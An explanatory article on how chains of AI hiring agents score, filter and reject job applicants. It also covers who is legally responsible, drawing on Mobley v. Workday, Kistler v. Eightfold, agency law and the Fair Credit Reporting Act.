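# Accountability for hiring decisions made by chains of AI agents

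## How do several AI agents come to decide who gets an interview?

Older recruitment software compared résumés with a job description and returned a ranked list, which a recruiter read from the top. Newer software takes over more of the recruiter's work. It reads the posting, searches for people who fit it, scores them, writes to them and books the interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) traces this change through 40 representative works, from software that judges one person against one job to software that runs a multi-step workflow.

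The newer programs are AI agents, meaning software that carries out a task in several steps with some freedom of choice and may hand parts of it to other software. Most run on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to follow instructions in plain language. A delegation chain forms when one agent passes part of a task to another, often one that a different company runs. The coordinating agent receives the employer's request and distributes the work.

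Zhao and Wei object to the habit of treating everything that happens before an applicant is invited to an interview or hears nothing as one "AI match score". Software may look for candidates, estimate whether a person meets the stated requirements, predict whether that person would reply, or recommend an interview, and each of these decisions rests on different data. A match score (a number or rank for how well a candidate fits a job) can mix them. A low score may mean that the applicant lacks a licence the job requires, or only that the software predicts they won't reply.

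### From the posting to a set of profiles

Hiring Assistant, which LinkedIn sells to recruiters, begins by translating job descriptions, postings and the notes a recruiter takes when a role opens into qualifications, according to ERE, a trade publication for recruiters. It sorts these into must-haves and nice-to-haves, according to *LinkedIn’s first agent, Hiring Assistant, expands availability globally after first year* (DeRose, 2025). Software can drop a candidate who lacks a must-have, while a missing nice-to-have only lowers the candidate's score.

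The criteria need not come from the job posting. A recruiter can name a "perfect" candidate, and Hiring Assistant will infer that person's skills and look for similar profiles. Hiring Assistant 2, which LinkedIn announced in the autumn of 2026, also draws on the recruiter's past choices. In LinkedIn's example, reported in *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot* (Hutchinson, 2026), a recruiter asks for a product manager and gets one who lives near the office, works in retail and has mid-level experience, because the recruiter's earlier hires fitted that description. An applicant could not learn these preferences from the posting. The next agent in the chain receives a list of criteria, which on its own does not show which ones the hiring manager asked for and which the software inferred.

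The search comes next. LinkedIn built Hiring Assistant as a group of agents coordinated by one it calls the "supervisor". Plumb (2025) reports in *What enterprise leaders can learn from LinkedIn’s success with AI agents* that the supervisor takes the recruiter's requirements and gives context to a sourcing agent, which searches for candidates and explains why each might fit. All communication runs through the supervisor. Other sub-agents may write outreach messages or query the employer's applicant tracking system, the database where it keeps applications, according to Computer Weekly's *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time*.

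Search results don't show the people the search missed. Zhao and Wei note that testing on fixed pairs of person and job is weak evidence of whether a search reaches the right people in a large database, so a maker can report high accuracy on such a test even if its search overlooks good candidates. Past applicants can also be found again. Workday (2026), a large supplier of personnel software, says in a datasheet for its recruiting agents that relevant past applicants and current employees appear automatically when a role opens.

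### Scores, shortlists and silence

Workday's Recruiting & Mobility Agent then grades the candidates against the job requirements. LinkedIn's software adds each candidate's activity on the platform, "Open to Work" setting, and readiness to answer LinkedIn messages. These signals show how receptive a candidate may be, but they don't measure skill. Zhao and Wei distinguish "qualification", meaning evidence measured against job-related criteria, from "preference", meaning willingness on either side.

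A scoring agent may also look beyond what the applicant sent. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes a research prototype that builds a profile from the résumé, screening answers and code assignments, then checks it against public data. It scores technical and cultural fit, with explicit deductions for risk, and a person validates the result. On 64 real applicants for one Python engineering job, the system needed 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, compared with 3.33 for an experienced recruiter. Because the test covered only one job and one recruiter, it is evidence mainly about speed.

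The scoring agent passes on a grade or rank, usually with a written reason. Prashanthi Padmabhan, a vice-president of engineering at LinkedIn, told Computer Weekly that the company's Hiring Assistant gives "explanations and evidence" for its top candidates. The underlying data and the weight of each item are usually not passed on, and the reader cannot tell from the reason alone whether it is what affected the score. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a further difficulty with language models. The employer's rules and the applicant's material may both reach the model as ordinary text, so the system has to distinguish evidence of a qualification from an instruction inserted by someone without authority.

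The shortlist decides which profiles a recruiter will read. In its announcement of Hiring Assistant 2, LinkedIn claims that recruiters find qualified matches while reviewing 83% fewer profiles, and that applicants the software rates as top matches are 2.6 times more likely to get an interview than those it rates lower. LinkedIn presents the 83% as time saved, but it also reflects how many profiles recruiters no longer open. The company treats the higher interview rate as a sign of quality, though it could equally result from recruiters following the software's ratings.

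Padmabhan says that the recruiter makes the final call and that Hiring Assistant does not make "autonomous choices". That is true of the candidates on the list, but as *Can AI Judge You?* points out, a screening system can influence which applications get attention and how they come across, even when recruiters keep formal authority.

Agents reject most applicants by leaving their profiles out of what they forward, and nothing further happens. Software can also decide in an applicant's favour. Workday's Candidate Experience Agent screens people for basic qualifications, then finds a slot in the team's calendars and books an interview for anyone who qualifies. Workday's description includes no recruiter between screening and booking, though an employer might well add one.

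### What employers can buy, and what is still a demonstration

Employers already use these products. DeRose reports that about 500 companies and 8,000 users had Hiring Assistant before its general release in September 2025. A year later LinkedIn counted more than 20,000 companies using its "agentic hiring solutions", among them AMD, Cisco and Zillow, and it scheduled the upgrade to Hiring Assistant 2 for November 2026 onwards. This is LinkedIn's own count, and it covers customers, not the applicants the software screened. Constellation Research's *Workday aims to be system of record for AI agents, digital labor* reports that Workday has more than 10,500 customer organisations, but that figure covers all its customers, not just those using its recruiting agents. Neither company's figure shows how many employers run a chain that crosses from one company's agents to another's.

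Employers can nonetheless buy the parts for such a chain. Hiring Assistant can connect to applicant tracking systems from Workday and other makers. Workday also runs a registry called the Agent System of Record, where employers can list other companies' agents alongside Workday's own. MSP Channel's *Workday introduces AI Agent Partner Network and Agent Gateway* gives the example of an interview-scheduling agent from Paradox, which was then an outside partner. Workday's recruiting package now includes Paradox's technology.

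According to the administrators' guide that Workday (2026) issued in July, its registry records each AI agent's name and description, who built it and on what platform, its skills, and the tools it may use. Reports on an agent's inputs and outputs exist only for agents that Workday built, although Workday promises on its product page "a complete view of your AI agents – even third-party agents". An employer can thus learn from the registry that a vendor's scoring agent exists and what it can do, but those reports do not show what it returned about a particular applicant.

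*Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google's open standard for linking AI agents from different makers directly, and used hiring as its showcase. More than 50 technology partners supported the launch in April 2025, including Workday, SAP and UKG, which all make personnel software. Under the standard, a "client" agent defines a task and sends it to a "remote" agent, which does the work and returns a result. The client finds a suitable remote agent by reading Agent Cards, short machine-readable files that describe what each agent can do.

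Google's announcement of the protocol gives one worked example, headed "A real-world example: candidate sourcing". A hiring manager asks an agent to find people who match a job listing, a location and a set of skills. The agent consults specialised agents to find candidates and suggests them to the manager. The manager then tells it to schedule interviews, and afterwards another agent helps with background checks. Despite the heading, this was a demonstration, since Google planned a production-ready version of the protocol only for later that year.

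In June 2025 Google handed the standard to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in a venture with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. The following month Surapaneni and Stephens (2025) announced version 0.3 and tools to build and sell agents that use it. This creates a market from which an employer's agent could pick vendors, but it is not evidence that employers already hire that way.

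### An invented employer and three vendors

Suppose an employer advertises a job and receives far more applications than its one recruiter can read. The recruiter gives the task to the employer's coordinating agent, which delegates it to agents of three other companies. Everything passes back through the coordinating agent, as in LinkedIn's design, but the recruiter looks only at the final shortlist.

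| Party | Task | What it passes on | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | Turns the posting into criteria and filters the applicants on them | The criteria, and the applicants who meet them | Which criterion removed each of the others, and where that criterion came from |
| Vendor B | Scores the remaining profiles, partly from outside data | A match score and a short reason for each person | The outside data, and how much each item counted |
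| Vendor C | Makes the shortlist | A few names in order | Why the line fell where it did |
| Recruiter | Chooses whom to interview | Invitations | Nothing about the people below the line, whom the recruiter never saw |

The case is invented, but each task in it has a counterpart in the products and prototypes above. An applicant can fail at a stage run by any of the three vendors or at the recruiter's review, and the four failures look alike from outside.

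### Three duties, and two meanings of "agent"

Such an applicant may be entitled to notice that software or a report about them plays a part in the decision, or played one in a rejection. They may also have a right to an explanation of the main reasons for the result. The third duty, a bias audit, is owed more to applicants as a group than to any one applicant. The auditor compares how often people of different sexes, races or ethnic groups pass a stage, to see whether a tool that looks neutral disproportionately excludes one group.

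No single U.S. statute requires notice, a bias audit and an explanation. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires notices when an employer rejects an applicant based wholly or partly on a report about them from another business. New York City requires a bias audit of certain hiring software, and several newer state laws deal with notice and explanation. Each law applies under different conditions and makes different parties responsible, and legislators wrote most of them with one employer and one tool in mind.

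Who bears a duty depends partly on the older, legal meaning of "agent". A legal agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal may have to answer for what its legal agent does, and in some circumstances the legal agent is liable too. An AI agent is neither a person nor a company, so it is not a legal agent, however independently it works, but the vendor that runs it may be one.

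Product terms blur who is responsible. In Workday's registry, an agent can run in "delegate mode", acting for a human with that worker's permissions, or in "ambient mode", acting as itself with its own permissions. The setting determines which records the agent may open, but not who is legally responsible for a rejection.

### Why a chain is harder than one tool

With a single screening tool, the employer knows who went in and who came out, and one vendor can explain how the tool works. In the invented case, that knowledge is split up. Vendor B scores only the people Vendor A let through and cannot tell whether A had already removed most of the older applicants. Vendor C works from B's scores without B's data. The coordinating agent has handled every list but has no access to the reasoning inside the vendors' systems. Google designed its protocol to let agents cooperate even when they do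 not share memory, tools or context. This suits companies that want to protect their methods, but an employer who wants a full account has to collect information from each of them.

The employer also cannot assume that several agents will pick the same people as a single tool. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) examines this question for résumé screening in which one AI agent evaluates for the employer and another argues for the candidate. The paper builds on earlier research on prediction, which found that two systems can behave much alike in aggregate but differ on individual cases. An employer that replaces one tool with a chain of agents might see the same number of interviews as before and not notice that different applicants are getting them.

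The list of vendors may not be final when the employer posts the job. Workday's registry relies on an administrator registering and activating each agent in advance. Under Google's protocol, a coordinating agent can instead read the available Agent Cards after applications arrive and pick whichever agent seems best for the task. If the coordinating agent found Vendor B this way, nobody on the employer's staff compared B with its competitors, asked where its outside data came from, or saw a bias audit before B scored its first applicant.

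## Is the employer or the vendor legally responsible for a rejection?

An employer stays responsible for discrimination in its hiring when another company does the screening. The main federal statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles city department that made women pay more than men towards their pensions, and remarked that an employer can't avoid its duties by "delegating discriminatory programs to corporate shells". Judge Rita Lin relied on that remark in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), which considered whether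 the company that supplies the screening software can also be liable.

The employer's legal risk depends on what the applicant tries to prove. A disparate impact claim doesn't require intent, so an employer can be liable for the effects of a vendor's software even if nobody on the employer's staff understands it. An intentional discrimination claim requires proof that someone meant to disadvantage the applicant's group, so an employer could defend itself by arguing that it knew nothing of a vendor's biased filter.

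Few applicants have sued over AI hiring tools. Experts cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, say that many applicants may not know an employer used AI and that suits over new technology are complicated. The case that has gone furthest in testing a vendor's liability names no employer as a defendant.

### When "employer" includes a vendor

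Each of the three statutes defines "employer" as a person with a minimum number of employees (fifteen, or twenty under the age statute) and "any agent" of such a person. Workday, the defendant in that case, argued that "any agent" only makes an employer liable for what its legal agents do. Lin read the phrase more broadly, as making the legal agent itself an employer. On that reading, the ban on discrimination applies to the legal agent directly, and an applicant can sue it.

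Other federal appeals courts had already reached the same conclusion where an employer delegated a function that employers traditionally perform. In *Spirt* (1982), a company that administered retirement benefits used mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. The Second Circuit held the company liable under Title VII because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it. Lin noted that the court had looked at the function and did not consider whether clerks or a machine did the calculations.

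Workday's best precedent was *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a 1993 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California. It held that individual supervisors are not liable as legal agents of their employer. The court reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers, so it could hardly have meant to make individual employees liable, and that an employer facing damages will control its own staff. Lin found that neither reason applied to Workday, a large company whose customers, on the facts alleged, do not closely control its tools.

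Lin tested the point at the hearing with a hypothetical. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, on Workday's reading of the statutes, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination in her example.

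Workday did not raise its objections to the whole theory until the hearing, so Lin treated them as waived and answered them only in case they were not. She is also a trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow her rulings.

### What Lin decided in July 2024

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that use Workday's platform and was rejected each time. He alleges that one rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, and that another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched those of the contract role he already held there. He sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it, and Workday moved to dismiss the new version. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and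 decides only whether they support a plausible claim.

Mobley argued that Workday was an "employment agency", which the statutes regulate separately from employers. Lin dismissed that theory for good because an employment agency procures workers for employers or jobs for workers, and screening people who have already applied is not procuring them. Mobley had found the postings himself and encountered Workday's software only after deciding to apply. That reasoning may not protect the vendors of newer AI agents, many of which search for candidates. A vendor whose agent does this looks much more like an employment agency than Workday did in Mobley's complaint, and an employment agency breaks the law if it refuses to refer someone on a prohibited ground.

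Lin allowed the theory that Workday was a legal agent of its customers to proceed. Mobley had quoted Workday's website, which promised to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Together with the rejections in the middle of the night, this made it plausible that employers had delegated rejections to Workday. Lin reasoned that if an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's legal agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that merely carries the rejection is not an agent either. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, did more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way", since it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

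Lin also let Mobley pursue disparate impact claims based on race, age and disability. His rejections supported these claims because the jobs were in many industries but all involved Workday. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a disparate effect is not the same as intending it, but left room for Mobley to bring them back if the evidence changed. She did not rule on his remaining theory, that Workday was an "indirect employer" that interferes with people's access to jobs elsewhere.

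### The collective, and what 1.1 billion counts

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join the age claim. The age statute allows such collective actions, but each member must opt in. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened. The AI's result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire, and must either have reached the employer or caused an automatic rejection.

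Workday replied that the collective had no members, because its software does not recommend or screen out anyone. Lin contrasted this with Workday's own answers to the plaintiffs' questions, which described a feature called Candidate Skills Match. It compares the skills in a posting with those in an application and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that someone rated "low" could count as having been refused a recommendation, but left the parties to work out where to draw the line. She also held that Mobley's theory did not require the software to reject anyone by itself, because it could take part in the decision in other ways. If that view holds, a vendor can't avoid responsibility just because a recruiter makes the final decision.

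The collective excludes people whom the software screened only on criteria that the employer alone had selected. For them, Workday would again be like the maker of a spreadsheet. In the invented case, if Vendor A's software only applies the hiring manager's list of criteria, A resembles the spreadsheet maker. If the software infers criteria from a "perfect" candidate or from the recruiter's past hires, as some products now do, A has helped set the criteria.

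Reports of the case often repeat a figure of 1.1 billion, which comes from Workday's statement to the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" during the period. One person can send hundreds of applications, so the figure is not the size of the collective. It is also not a count of rejections by AI, because it includes applications that a human turned down at an employer using Workday's platform. Workday argued that notice might have to go to hundreds of millions of people, and offered this as a reason not to send notices at all. Lin called the figure a rough estimate that ignored the limits in the definition, and added that the scale of alleged discrimination was no reason to keep quiet about it.

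Preliminary certification only means that people receive notice and can join. Lin had not yet weighed the evidence on whether their cases are alike. Workday argued that the software of HiredScore, a company it had bought in 2024, was a separate product with different algorithms. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin left that dispute for later. Two months after the certification, she widened the group to include applicants whom the HiredScore features had scored or screened, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that used those features. Workday could leave a customer off the list only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never scored or screened candidates with the AI features.

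The customer list matters beyond this lawsuit because rejected applicants normally lack this kind of information. They cannot tell from a rejection email whether the employer had switched the software on.

### Direct liability in California, and the rulings since

The plaintiffs later added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Mobley's earlier claim under that statute, which accused Workday of aiding and abetting discrimination by its customers, failed in 2024. He needed to name employers that had discriminated and show that Workday knew, but he did neither.

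On 22 June 2026 Lin let the new California claims proceed on a different legal basis. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a law firm commentary by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the ruling. Workday had argued that, as a legal agent, it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin rejected this, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision about a company that ran medical screenings of job applicants for employers. *Raines* established that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable for its own part in regulated activities it carries out for an employer. An applicant could therefore win against a vendor under California law without first proving a case against any employer.

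Lin also found that claims by people living outside California had enough of a link to the state. HR Dive reported that Workday did not dispute having designed and maintained the tools at its California headquarters. A vendor based there may therefore face a claim under California law from an applicant in Ohio who applied for a job in Texas. Lin struck another theory, that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff, but only because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

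The rulings since June have been procedural. In early July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately to the Ninth Circuit on whether older applicants may sue for disparate impact, because the appeal would not bring the case closer to its end, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026). In the spring, a judge had ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's running list of developments, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

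On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which quotes the filings, reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argued that two different companies built the disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches the features on and configures them. Both requests were still pending in mid-November. Lin will now look at evidence, after mostly having to accept the plaintiffs' allegations at earlier stages.

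No judge or jury has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings also haven't settled what the employers that rejected Mobley might owe him, since he didn't sue them.

### Who holds the power to decide?

Lin said little about what makes someone a legal agent apart from the function the employer delegates. Chang's essay *Algorithm as Agent* (*Stanford Law Review Online*, 2026) tries to give Lin's conclusion a stronger legal basis. Title VII doesn't define "agent". The Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992) that an undefined term with a settled meaning in the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, normally keeps that meaning in a statute. Chang therefore turns to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law on agency. Its definition requires that the agent act on the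 principal's behalf and under its control, and that both agree to the arrangement.

It is difficult to show that an employer controls a vendor, because the employer can't see the vendor's decision rules or supervise them as they run. A vendor could therefore argue that it is an independent contractor and outside the statute. Chang answers that, under the common law, the test is whether the principal has a right of control, even if it seldom uses that right. An employer can end the contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. Similarly, a professional can be a client's legal agent even if the client has no right to direct the professional's judgement.

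The essay only partly resolves a tension over customers' control. Lin distinguished *Miller* partly because customers do not tightly control Workday's tools, which made it worthwhile to hold Workday liable separately, but the common-law definition requires that customers have some control. So a vendor is most exposed to liability where the employer keeps a right to intervene and rarely uses it. This may well be the usual arrangement, but if a court adopts Chang's approach, plaintiffs will have to prove it contract by contract.

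Under Chang's test, a vendor is a legal agent if it holds the power to decide. Workday meets this test if, as the plaintiffs claim, it rejects people before any human opens the file. A company that supplies a candidate database with no scoring or filtering does not. Products that make a recommendation and leave the rejection to a recruiter are harder to classify. Chang argues that the vendor is a legal agent if recruiters almost never depart from the recommendation, because it is then effectively a rejection, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several.

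Applying this test requires evidence of what recruiters do, which applicants don't have when they file a lawsuit. Chang suggests they could point to marketing claims about time saved, or to figures showing that people below a certain score never get interviews. LinkedIn, for example, claims that recruiters using its Hiring Assistant review 83% fewer profiles. That would not prove that recruiters rubber-stamp the list, because they might read the remaining profiles carefully.

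A Workday spokesperson told HR Dive that its tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and that customers "maintain full control" of their hiring. Full control suggests that customers never delegated the decision, but control by the customer is also an element of legal agency, which a vendor would want to deny. Workday's better argument is therefore the factual one, that recruiters really do decide and its ratings are just something they can look at. That argument would be weaker under Lin's broader reading, where taking part in the decision is enough, than under Chang's test.

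Another line of defence relies on changes in federal law and policy. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these statutes, backed Mobley in 2024 and cited its own guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Also in 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts must not defer to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

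Chang argues persuasively that none of these changes affects the legal-agent theory. Lin based her reading on the words of the statutes and earlier court decisions, and did not cite the withdrawn guidance. Workday has used the *Loper Bright* argument against the ruling on older applicants, but not against the ruling on legal agents. The changes do mean that applicants can expect less help from the government and will mostly have to bring these cases themselves.

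Chang is less convincing on how settled the theory is. The essay treats Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers as having reached the same position independently. But the lawyers wrote the current complaint for Lin's court after she had accepted the theory, and the regulators also finalised their text after her order. Their agreement shows that the idea has spread, which is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations.

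### A vendor that another vendor's software chose

*Mobley* concerns one vendor that has a contract with each employer. In a delegation chain, an employer may never have dealt with the company that scored its applicants. The closest parallel in the case is Workday's Assessment Connector. Workday said at a hearing, without offering evidence, that the Connector links employers to other companies' AI features. The plaintiffs allege that the Connector learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends them less often. If Workday's description is accurate, some applicants may have been rejected based on an assessment by a third company that isn't a defendant.

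In the invented case, Vendor B's AI agent produces the match scores. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it does something nobody foresaw, so a program can't appoint a legal agent. If software picked Vendor B, the legal question is therefore whose software it was. Chang's closing line, that the algorithm was always the agent, is best read as rhetoric, since under the essay's own argument the vendor is the legal agent.

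If the employer's own coordinating agent picked B from the available Agent Cards, the employer picked B. It makes little difference that no one on the staff knew B's name. Under the common law a person can agree through conduct, which includes running software set up to hire vendors. B shows its agreement by returning the scores. Whether B is the employer's legal agent also depends on whether the employer has a right to control it. With a standing contract, the employer could demand changes or inspect the results. If its software bought one batch of scores from a stranger, the employer can do little except buy elsewhere next time, and B looks more like a seller than a legal agent.

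Suppose Vendor A agreed to screen the applicants and its software passed the scoring on to B. Under the *Restatement*, B is a subagent if A appointed it to do part of what A had agreed to do for the employer. A subagent is a legal agent of both A and the employer, and A is responsible to the employer for what the subagent does. The applicant could then bring a claim against the employer, A, and B, provided that B's scores helped decide who advanced.

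A can appoint a subagent only with authority from the employer. A clause in A's contract that allows subcontractors would usually settle the matter. If the contract doesn't address subcontracting, A would have to show that the employer's conduct reasonably led it to believe it could pass the work on, perhaps because the employer knew that A's product uses other companies' agents. If the employer had insisted that A do the scoring itself, B would not be the employer's legal agent under the common law. The employer could approve B's role afterwards, but it would generally have to know about that role first. The employer would still be responsible for its own selection procedure, and A for the screening it took on.

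Lin's emphasis on function gives an applicant a more direct way to argue that B is liable. Scoring candidates so that a shortlist can leave most of them out is a traditional hiring function, whoever performs it. But in the cases she relied on, the employer had delegated the function directly to the company in question, and no ruling in *Mobley* extends them to a vendor hired by another vendor. To do that, a court would have to decide that the work still counts as a traditional hiring function when one vendor passes it to another. This seems the more sensible result, because otherwise a vendor could avoid liability by subcontracting the part of its product that evaluates candidates.

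California's text is better suited to the problem. Its October 2025 regulations, which Chang quotes, count as an agent anyone who does an employer's traditional work for it, "directly or indirectly", including through an automated decision system. "Indirectly" could naturally cover a vendor brought in by another vendor, but Lin's June 2026 ruling involved no such vendor, so this is still only a reading of the regulation. Under *Raines*, the vendor must also have at least five employees. Workday met that minimum, but a start-up with three staff and thousands of AI agents might not.

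Even if B is liable in principle, applicants may struggle to build a case against it. Mobley could infer discrimination from more than 100 rejections because they all involved the same platform, and Lin allowed a collective because its members had all faced what she called a unified policy. If coordinating agents pick a different scoring vendor for each job, applicants no longer have a shared platform or policy to point to. Workday is already making a version of this argument about two sets of features that it now owns. The employer would be easier to identify, but one applicant's rejection by one employer is very little evidence of disparate impact. Companies can agree by contract which of them will cover the losses, but that doesn't help the applicant find out whom to sue.

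### Companies that only supply a model

Vendor B probably did not build the language model inside its scoring agent. Chang considers an employer that downloads a publicly available model and runs it itself. The model's developer has not agreed to act for that employer and may not know it exists, so the employer has no legal agent and is liable for what it does with the model. The same reasoning applies when Vendor B downloads a model, because the developer has supplied only part of the scoring agent and B has taken on the task of judging applicants.

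Legal responsibility is less clear when the developer runs the model on its own computers and sells access. Here Chang relies on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia trial court decided in OpenAI's favour in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question, received a false answer, and recognised the error within about an hour and a half. Chang argues that the journalist remained the decision-maker, having chosen the question and judged the answer. By analogy, a recruiter who pastes a résumé into a general chatbot, asks for a summary and then weighs it has not delegated the decision to the chatbot's developer.

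The analogy weakens when software sends the requests and nobody checks the answers. Suppose that Vendor B sends 5,000 applications to a hosted model, tells it to rate each from one to ten, and passes on whatever comes back. The model then determines the ratings. Its developer is still closer to the spreadsheet maker than to Workday, because B is the company that agreed to judge applicants and the developer sells the same access to people who want recipes or translations. But Lin's spreadsheet was outside the law because it took no part in deciding whom to hire, and a model that rates every applicant clearly does. On the common-law view, the developer would probably not be liable, because it never agreed to act for the employer. On the strictest reading of Lin's test, it might be, especially if it began to market the model for screening job applicants.

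## Does an AI agent's score of a candidate count as a consumer report?

If a match score is a consumer report, applicants can claim notice, a copy and the correction of errors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, even if the software treats every group alike. An applicant who sues a vendor for discrimination, by contrast, has to connect the rejection to race, age, disability or another protected trait.

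The test case is *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*. Eightfold, a California company that sells hiring software, asked a federal court to dismiss the case, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by 1 September, according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a survey by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Without a ruling, the best guides are the wording of the Act and some older cases, mostly about mortgages.

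### Two definitions that depend on each other

Section 1681a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code defines a consumer report as a communication of information, in any form, by a consumer reporting agency. The information must bear on a person's creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. It must also be used, expected to be used, or collected as a factor in deciding whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or certain other purposes. The section defines "employment purposes" to include promotion, reassignment and retention as well as hiring.

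Most of this definition is broad. The information need only be a factor, "in whole or in part", so a score can qualify even if a recruiter also reads the résumé and makes the final decision. "Personal characteristics" has no separate definition and clearly covers more than finances.

The definition is narrower about who sends the report, which must be a consumer reporting agency. An agency must be a "person", which includes companies but not software, so an AI agent can't be one, though the company that runs it can. To qualify, the company must charge fees or dues, or work as a non-profit cooperative. It must regularly engage in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers in order to furnish consumer reports to third parties. It must also use some means of interstate commerce, which any online vendor does.

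A report about a candidate is a consumer report only if a consumer reporting agency sends it, and a company is such an agency only if it intends to supply consumer reports, so each definition depends on the other. An employer's own recruiter who writes "weak candidate" in a file does not create a consumer report, but an outside company that sells the same assessment to employers might.

Congress excluded from the definition of a consumer report any report that contains information "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the consumer and whoever makes the report. A former employer can thus tell a new one that a worker was often late without becoming a consumer reporting agency. A vendor has only a weak argument that an applicant who fills in a form on its website has had such a transaction with it, because the form describes the applicant's jobs with other employers. If the vendor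 adds information from anywhere else, the word "solely" rules out the exclusion.

Another exclusion covers recruiters who find people jobs, but only for what would otherwise be an "investigative" report, meaning one based on interviews with neighbours, friends, associates or others who know the person. The recruiter also needs the candidate's consent before collecting the information and again before passing it to the employer. An AI agent that only searches profiles conducts no interviews, so the exclusion doesn't cover its vendor. The vendor of an agent that phones referees might be covered if it obtained both consents.

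### What the applicants allege

Erin Kistler, a product manager with about 19 years' experience, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025. Sruti Bhaumik applied in July 2025 to manage technical programmes in "Responsible AI" at Microsoft and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview. Their lawyers, Outten & Golden, filed the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* against Eightfold in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and Eightfold then moved the case to federal court. The two women want to represent everyone in the United States whom Eightfold's tools evaluated for a job. They also sue under a 1975 California statute that allows at least $10,000 per person, whereas the federal Act allows $100 to $1,000 per violation.

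Eightfold's Match Score runs from 0 to 5 in steps of half a point. The plaintiffs take their account of how it works largely from a post by one of the company's engineers. A language model first compares the posting and the résumé by meaning, so that a machine learning engineer at a finance start-up and a data scientist at an insurer can look similar despite their titles. The software then works out more specific features:

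- how far the candidate's skills overlap with those the job needs
- whether the candidate's past and likely future job titles fit the role
- how closely the candidate's former employers resemble the hiring company, and how likely the candidate is to join a company like it
- how similar the candidate is to the hiring manager and to people who have done well in the job

A further model, which learned from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs, blends these features into a prediction of success.

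Some of these features, such as an applicant's future job title and willingness to move, are predictions that do not appear in any résumé. According to *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, the platform also labels applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert". Those labels are much easier to describe as "personal characteristics" than an overlap of programming skills is.

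The evidence about Eightfold's sources is uneven. The company's sales material lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Crunchbase among the public sources its platform analyses. The plaintiffs also point to a privacy policy that covers data from LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub, but a privacy policy sets out what a company may collect, and that data need not have entered anyone's score. They allege that Eightfold used the two women's social media profiles, location data, device activity and cookies, but they do so "upon information and belief", which means that they think it true but can't yet prove it.

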